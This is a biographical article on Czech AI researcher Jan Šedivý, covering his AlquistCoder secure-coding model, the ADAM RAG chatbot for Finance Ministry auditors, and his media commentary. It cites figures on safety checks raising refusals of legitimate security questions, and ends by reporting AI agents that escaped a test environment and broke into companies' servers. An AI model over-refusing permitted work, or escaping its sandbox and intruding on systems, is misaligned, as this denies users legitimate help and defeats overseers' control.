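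On the same public benchmark, the safety checks raised refusals of legitimate security questions from 3.9% for the coding model alone to 12.0% for the full system, and raised the share of secure code by less than 1.5 percentage points. The filter on incoming requests was more useful against deliberate misuse. In December 2025 the team released a smaller version with 3.8 billion parameters, built on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, presumably because Amazon had restricted its own model to the contest. According to CIIRC's *Model Card for AlquistCoder (DPO)* (2025), this version alone scored 65.5% on the team's test of help with malicious requests, where lower is better. Training had evidently made it much better at writing secure code than at refusing such requests. With the filter, the score fell to 13.4%.

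On the team's hardest secure-coding test, the small model wrote insecure code in 15.1% of cases, compared with 49.7% for the original Phi-4-mini. It also solved slightly more problems on HumanEval, a standard programming test (77.4% compared with 74.4%). In the journal follow-up *AlquistCoder*, Kobza, Černý and colleagues (2026) also released the training data and tests, so other researchers can check these figures.

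### Alquist Insight and a question about EU funds

Alquist Insight, the group's tool for offices, answers questions from an organisation's own documents. Its main published example is ADAM, a version for the Czech Ministry of Finance's Audit Authority, which checks how Czech recipients spend EU money. In his November slides, *ALQUIST Insight*, Šedivý (2025) gives the scale as 200 auditors and 40,000 pages of rules. The rules often change and differ between funding programmes, so nobody could prepare every question in advance, which the Industrial Property Office's bot had required. ADAM instead uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages and an LLM then answers from them.

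Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a town that received a grant for a new school can count VAT as a project cost. Before the auditor asks, the software cuts the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists even if they use different words, so a rule about "eligible expenditure" can match a question about "costs".

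The auditor can first select the documents for the right funding programme, which matters because another programme may treat VAT differently. The software then turns the question into a list of numbers too and looks for the passages with the closest lists. RAG systems commonly measure closeness by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. To get q · d, the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the lengths of the lists, |q| and |d|, keeps the score between −1 and 1. A score near 1 means the passage and the question are about much the same thing.

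The LLM receives the question with the best passages and writes an answer, drawing on several documents if necessary. Šedivý explained in CIIRC's *Chatbot Adam assists Ministry of Finance auditors* that ADAM is meant to reply "I don't know" if the documents contain nothing relevant. ADAM opens the source page beside the answer and highlights the most relevant text so the auditor can check the rule. When a rule changes, an administrator can replace the file without retraining the LLM.

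In January 2025, the ministry confirmed in a freedom of information reply that it had begun piloting ADAM, a chatbot for its auditors' internal methods (Czech Ministry of Finance (2025)). Six other ministries supplied documents for testing. CTU ran the pilot at first. A move to a state data centre, planned for June, would have given ADAM access to non-public documents. Šedivý's November slides show it running in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so the plan may have been delayed or changed. The Czech Ministry of Finance's *Výroční zpráva o činnosti Auditního orgánu za rok 2025* (2026), the Audit Authority's annual report, states that the auditors use ADAM more and more, including to train staff.

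Šedivý led the CIIRC team, and five members of his group designed the RAG system and its accuracy tests. PromethistAI helped make the software robust, according to CIIRC's *EDIH CTU wins the AI Awards 2025 in the Public Administration category*. In his slides, Šedivý also lists the Industrial Property Office, Prague City Hall, Porsche, BMW, Škoda and Lego as partners of the Alquist group, but he doesn't specify what the group did for each or which of them use Alquist Insight.

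Clients who do not want to send documents to a cloud can run Alquist Insight on their own hardware, because the group uses open models and adapts them to each client. Šedivý recommends Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, an LLM with 100 billion parameters takes up about 50 gigabytes, so the machine has room for fairly large models. Šedivý warns clients that gathering enough data and checking its quality usually takes manual work.

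### The claim that RAG answers only what it knows

At a forum held by Seznam.cz, Šedivý said that, unlike many other systems, "the RAG algorithm only answers what it actually knows", according to CIIRC's *Jan Šedivý*. This is a reasonable description of what RAG is for, but it is too strong if taken literally, because both the search and the LLM can fail.

The search ranks passages by similarity, so some passage always comes first, even if none answers the question. It might find the VAT rule from an old version of the handbook, and the LLM could then repeat that rule accurately and still be wrong. The search might also miss the right passage, and an auditor could easily take an honest "I don't know" to mean that no rule exists.

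Even with the right passage, the LLM can make mistakes. If the rule allows VAT as a cost only when the town cannot reclaim it, the LLM may leave out the condition. It may also fill a gap in the passage with something plausible from its training, even when instructed to use only the supplied documents.

Šedivý's own 2023 slides list hallucinations, false statements that an LLM generates, first among the problems with conversational systems. Alquist Insight offers a separate component for validating facts, which would be largely unnecessary if RAG never went beyond its documents. CIIRC mentions the team's accuracy tests but gives no error rate or other results, so the claim remains unverified for ADAM.

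A RAG system can draw its answers from chosen documents, decline when it finds nothing relevant, and show its sources. This should reduce invented answers and make the remaining ones easier to catch if the auditor reads the highlighted page.

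## His present role and his commentary on AI in the Czech media

### His post and academic title

Šedivý is most likely still head of the Big Data and Cloud Computing group at CIIRC. CIIRC CTU's *Jan Šedivý on AI Summit in Paris* identified him as its head in February 2025. The group was still listed in September 2026 in the website menu on CIIRC CTU's *Korea and Czech Republic Open Joint Advanced Robotics Center in Prague*, but the menu does not name its head. In 2024 CIIRC CTU listed Šedivý as the group's only researcher, alongside four doctoral students who had all worked on Alquist.

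The Voicebot podcast called Šedivý "Professor" in 2021, but he is probably not one in the Czech sense. In the Czech Republic the president appoints professors, who then put "prof." before their names. Šedivý signed a September 2023 article in CTU's magazine, *Pražská technika*, as "Ing. Jan Šedivý, CSc.", which indicates an engineering degree and the Czechoslovak equivalent of a doctorate. The same issue uses "prof." and "doc." (associate professor) for his colleagues. A CIIRC CTU news list from around the turn of 2026 uses "prof." for his colleague Miroslav Svítek but not for Šedivý. The podcast presumably used "Professor" in the looser American sense of anyone who teaches at a university.

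### Broadcasts and podcasts since 2023

In his 2023 article, Šedivý wrote that Alquist's success had made the team popular with the media. Enthusiasts began to contact the team about chatbots, followed by companies that wanted better customer service. Journalists had another reason to call after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to CIIRC CTU's *How the ChatGPT works*, Lukáš Pilka interviewed Šedivý for the Update podcast in early 2023 about how ChatGPT worked and how developers could use it to build chatbots.

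Czech Television's news channel, ČT24, interviewed him during CIIRC's tenth anniversary celebrations, which ran from 30 May to 1 June 2023. CIIRC CTU's *Future of the Conversational AI* lists the topics as the institute's research, its practical uses and the future of the field. Neither announcement reports his answers, so the magazine article is the best guide to his views that year.

In the CTU article, he argued that academics need real customers because real users show them where a system is weak. His team had found most of its customers in the car industry, where speech is useful because drivers' hands and eyes are busy. The team built bots that told drivers which castle they could see on the right or which river they had just crossed. By combining the phone's contacts with past journeys, a bot could also remind a driver that he had bought flowers on the way to his last visit to his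 grandmother. Šedivý thought such uses were only beginning. He did not discuss privacy, although a reminder like this depends on a record of whom the driver visited and where he stopped.

He returned to ČT24 in February 2025 to comment on the AI summit in Paris. That October, Tomáš Poláček interviewed him for Host Reportéra, a podcast from the magazine Reportér. Around the turn of 2026 he contributed to a ČT24 report on the construction of large data centres for AI chips.

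On 7 March 2026, he appeared on *Události, komentáře z ekonomiky*, ČT24's economics discussion programme. The topics were AI on the modern battlefield and whether the current economic model would survive the rise of AI. CIIRC CTU (2026) published a five-point summary, which is the broadest account of his views on AI and society. The wording is the institute's, so the summary conveys his general position but not how strongly he put it.

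His latest known appearance was in spring 2026 on *De facto*, another Czech Television programme, where he explained how LLMs assess fake photos and videos. CIIRC CTU introduced him as its expert on LLMs, and the topic partly matched that expertise. An LLM that accepts pictures typically divides an image into small squares, converts each square into a list of numbers and then predicts a written answer, much as it does with text. It may detect a shadow that falls the wrong way or nonsensical text on a street sign. Engineers train specialised detectors on large collections of real and fake images, and these detectors can find faint statistical traces in the pixels that viewers cannot see. An LLM has the advantage of giving reasons for its assessment, but it can hallucinate them.

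Czech Television has also invited image specialists to discuss fakes. Barbara Zitová, who heads the image information department at ÚTIA, an institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences, appeared on its main news programme in January 2026, according to ÚTIA's *Risks of videos created by artificial intelligence* (2026). Jan Čech, a researcher at CTU, spoke on the same programme about detecting fake photos and videos and noted an improving trend. Their research is closer to detecting fakes than Šedivý's, but he is better placed to explain what happens when someone asks a chatbot whether a photo is real.

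### Jobs and retraining

According to the summary from CIIRC CTU, Šedivý says AI can now analyse data, write text and help with programming, all of which only people used to do. He therefore expects some occupations to gradually disappear or change substantially, and new kinds of jobs to emerge. He says companies and employees will have to learn to work with the technology or risk becoming uncompetitive.

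His own group's products support the first part of this argument. AlquistCoder writes Python, and CIIRC reports that Šedivý demonstrated software at the Seznam.cz forum that produces charts and analyses from spoken requests. A manager could ask it what had happened in a region over the past week, a question that might once have gone to an analyst.

The prediction that new jobs will emerge is harder to test. The best case for it comes from economic history. *Umělá inteligence nám práci nevezme. Změní ji*, a blog post from the Czech fiscal council (Národní rozpočtová rada), accepts that AI will make some routine writing, analysis of tables and customer service pointless. It notes that a large part of the population depended on farming only a few generations ago. Machinery, better fertiliser and improved logistics let far fewer people grow far more food. Anyone counting only the jobs of the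 time would have predicted a catastrophe, but people moved into other work.

The move out of farming took generations, while an office worker whose job disappears needs another within months, so the comparison is reassuring only about the very long run. Farm machinery also did not replace factory and office work, so displaced labourers could take those jobs. The same LLM can analyse a table, write a letter and write a computer program, so several of the obvious alternatives for an office worker may shrink at the same time. Retraining helps only if the new skill stays valuable for longer than it takes to learn.

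One of Šedivý's own projects complicates the advice to retrain. In the CTU article, he described apps that guide workers through procedures on automated production lines. Training new workers takes a long time because the manuals are huge, and newcomers often have nobody to ask. Each morning, a worker receives the day's tasks on a phone and chooses one. The app gives instructions one step at a time and waits for the worker to finish each step. The worker can ask a question aloud at any point and hear an answer drawn from the manual. The app also records how quickly the worker completes each operation. Šedivý said his team was developing such apps for partners including T-Mobile and the drug maker Zentiva.

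A tool like this makes it easier to start a new job, which supports his view that people can adapt. It also reduces the advantage of an experienced worker who knows the line by heart, since a beginner with a phone can do more of the work. AI may lower the skill a job requires, and perhaps the pay, without eliminating the job. CIIRC's summary does not cover this possibility.

The auditors' growing use of ADAM fits the prediction that jobs will change, but one office is too little evidence to judge what will happen across the labour market. The prediction includes no dates or numbers, so almost any outcome short of mass unemployment would be consistent with it.

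### Europe's lag behind the United States and China

According to CIIRC CTU's summary, Šedivý said that Europe is behind the United States and China in AI because both countries invest much more and have strong technology companies.

His group's work supports the part of this claim about the United States but does not test the comparison with China. AlquistCoder and ADAM used models or cloud computing from the American companies Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, and even the computer he recommends for avoiding the cloud comes from Nvidia, which is also American. A Czech public authority and a Czech university thus depended on American suppliers for much of the technology behind their own AI tools.

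Alquist's victory in 2021 also supports his explanation. Prague had the talent, but an American company ran the contest and paid for it. But one team is a small sample, and winning a chatbot contest is much easier than training a leading language model.

Funding has been a concern at CIIRC for years. In the same 2023 issue of *Pražská technika*, Vladimír Mařík, one of the institute's leading figures, complained that it had lost all its long-term domestic funding within ten months. He said the Czech technology agency had declared AI, robotics and cybersecurity a priority but then chosen no project in the area.

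The Czech Republic has made some progress since then. In autumn 2025, a headline on CIIRC CTU's *Reportér podcast* page announced that the country had secured an "AI factory" and a new AI supercomputer. In spring 2026, CIIRC CTU reported the launch of a National Centre for Artificial Intelligence at the university, which is meant to connect research with practice and deliver dozens of concrete solutions. These projects could help Czech companies use AI well, which may matter more to the economy than owning a leading model. They do less to address the shortage of large European AI companies that Šedivý described.

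### Regulation, security and military use

On regulation, CIIRC CTU reports only that Šedivý thinks society will have to deal with the rules, security and ethics of AI. Its summary does not mention any law or measure he supports or opposes.

His production-line app measures each worker's speed, so someone has to decide who may see the figures and whether they can affect pay. Another of his projects, PromethistAI's well-being app Elysai, talks to users about their problems, especially in relationships. In his 2023 article, Šedivý wrote that its photorealistic characters could form a close bond with users, and that some people got so used to the characters that they considered them friends. He presented this as a success and did not discuss what might happen if a lonely user came to depend on a character, or if the company changed or shut down that character.

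He has done more practical work on security. Organisations can adopt AlquistCoder's safeguards or run Alquist Insight without the cloud before any law requires it. These technical measures do not settle what the law should require of organisations that do not adopt them.

Military AI was one of the two topics of the March 2026 programme, but none of CIIRC's five points deals with it, and his views on it are unknown. His main projects have all been civilian. He could explain how a speech recogniser handles noise or why a language model makes mistakes, both of which matter to soldiers, but he has no evident expertise in weapons or military strategy.

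### The limits of AI

In the headline of the Host Reportéra episode, Šedivý looks forward to a humanoid robot that will weed his garden in a few years. This reads more like a cheerful hope than a forecast. Weeding is difficult for a robot, which has to tell a weed from a seedling, reach it without stepping on other plants, and pull hard enough to remove the root without breaking the stem. Robotics is also outside his field, and CIIRC has a separate department for it.

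CIIRC CTU's introduction to the episode is much less optimistic. It says that AI will never exceed certain limits and will never learn to make good jokes, although it might produce an original one by accident. The introduction does not attribute these claims to Šedivý. He may have said something similar in the interview, or the writer may have exaggerated a passing remark to make a good opening.

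The claim about jokes, whoever made it, has a reasonable argument behind it. An LLM learns to predict likely text, while a joke depends on a turn that the listener did not expect, so a model that favours likely continuations will tend to repeat familiar jokes. But after a good set-up, a clever, unexpected punchline may be more probable than a dull sentence, and developers can also train a model on people's ratings of its jokes. There is also no agreed test of a good joke, so the claim that AI has not yet made one is hard to disprove.

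"Never" is also a risky word in this field. In Alquist, generated text went from a last resort to the centre of the design in six years. A claim that a limit is permanent needs a reason why progress must stop, and the text contains none.

### His standing as a commentator

Most of Šedivý's invitations come from Czech Television, and others come from podcasts and industry events. Seznam.cz, which hosted his talk on RAG, had earlier supported his student summer camp. His employer, CIIRC, announced most of these appearances, so the list may omit any it chose not to publicise.

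He is most qualified to explain speech recognition, chatbots, language models and systems that answer from documents. He has built all of these, in some cases for decades, and has seen them fail with real users. Data centres are partly within his expertise, since he returned to CTU to teach cloud computing, but their effect on the electricity supply is a question for other specialists. On employment, European industrial policy, regulation and war, he offers the opinions of an experienced engineer. His reported views on those subjects are moderate and fairly common, and CIIRC's summary cites none of his own research to support them.

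He also has a stake in the technology he explains. His group develops AI tools for companies and public bodies, and The Org's directory lists him as a co-founder of PromethistAI. This gives him practical knowledge that many commentators lack, but also a reason to emphasise what the products can do. In the 2023 article he praised the company's products at length and wrote that "several doctoral students" had founded it, without mentioning any role of his own. The article refers to him in the third person in places, so an editor may have changed the wording. Even so, readers would have wanted to know about his connection to the company. Similarly, when he said at the Seznam.cz forum that RAG answers only from the information it has, the audience would have wanted to know that his group builds such systems for clients.

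He has no known public position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. The subject does not appear in CIIRC's summaries, but these are short and he may have discussed it on air. His work on secure code does not establish his position, because it deals with people misusing an assistant and mistakes in the code it writes, not AI systems acting against their operators' wishes.

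Among other Czech commentators, the AI expert Jan Romportl warned that AI could gradually deprive humanity of control over its fate, but said it could also help with disease, energy and climate change, according to Impuls' *Pokud vznikne psychopatická AI, jsme v loji všichni* (2026). Michal Pěchouček, an AI researcher and CTU's new rector, does not fear an AI takeover. He told the magazine Hrot that the greatest danger is people gradually losing their ability to make decisions, CTU reported in May 2026. Novinky.cz's *Čeká svět AI apokalypsa?* (2026) found no consensus among experts on whether AI threatens humanity's existence.

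In July 2026, it emerged that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the servers of companies that knew nothing about the test. Šedivý did not take part in Czech Radio's debate *Máme AI agenty pod kontrolou?* (2026), in which the writer Patrick Zandl blamed the people who had set the task and the journalist Petr Koubský argued that society is far more resilient than people think.
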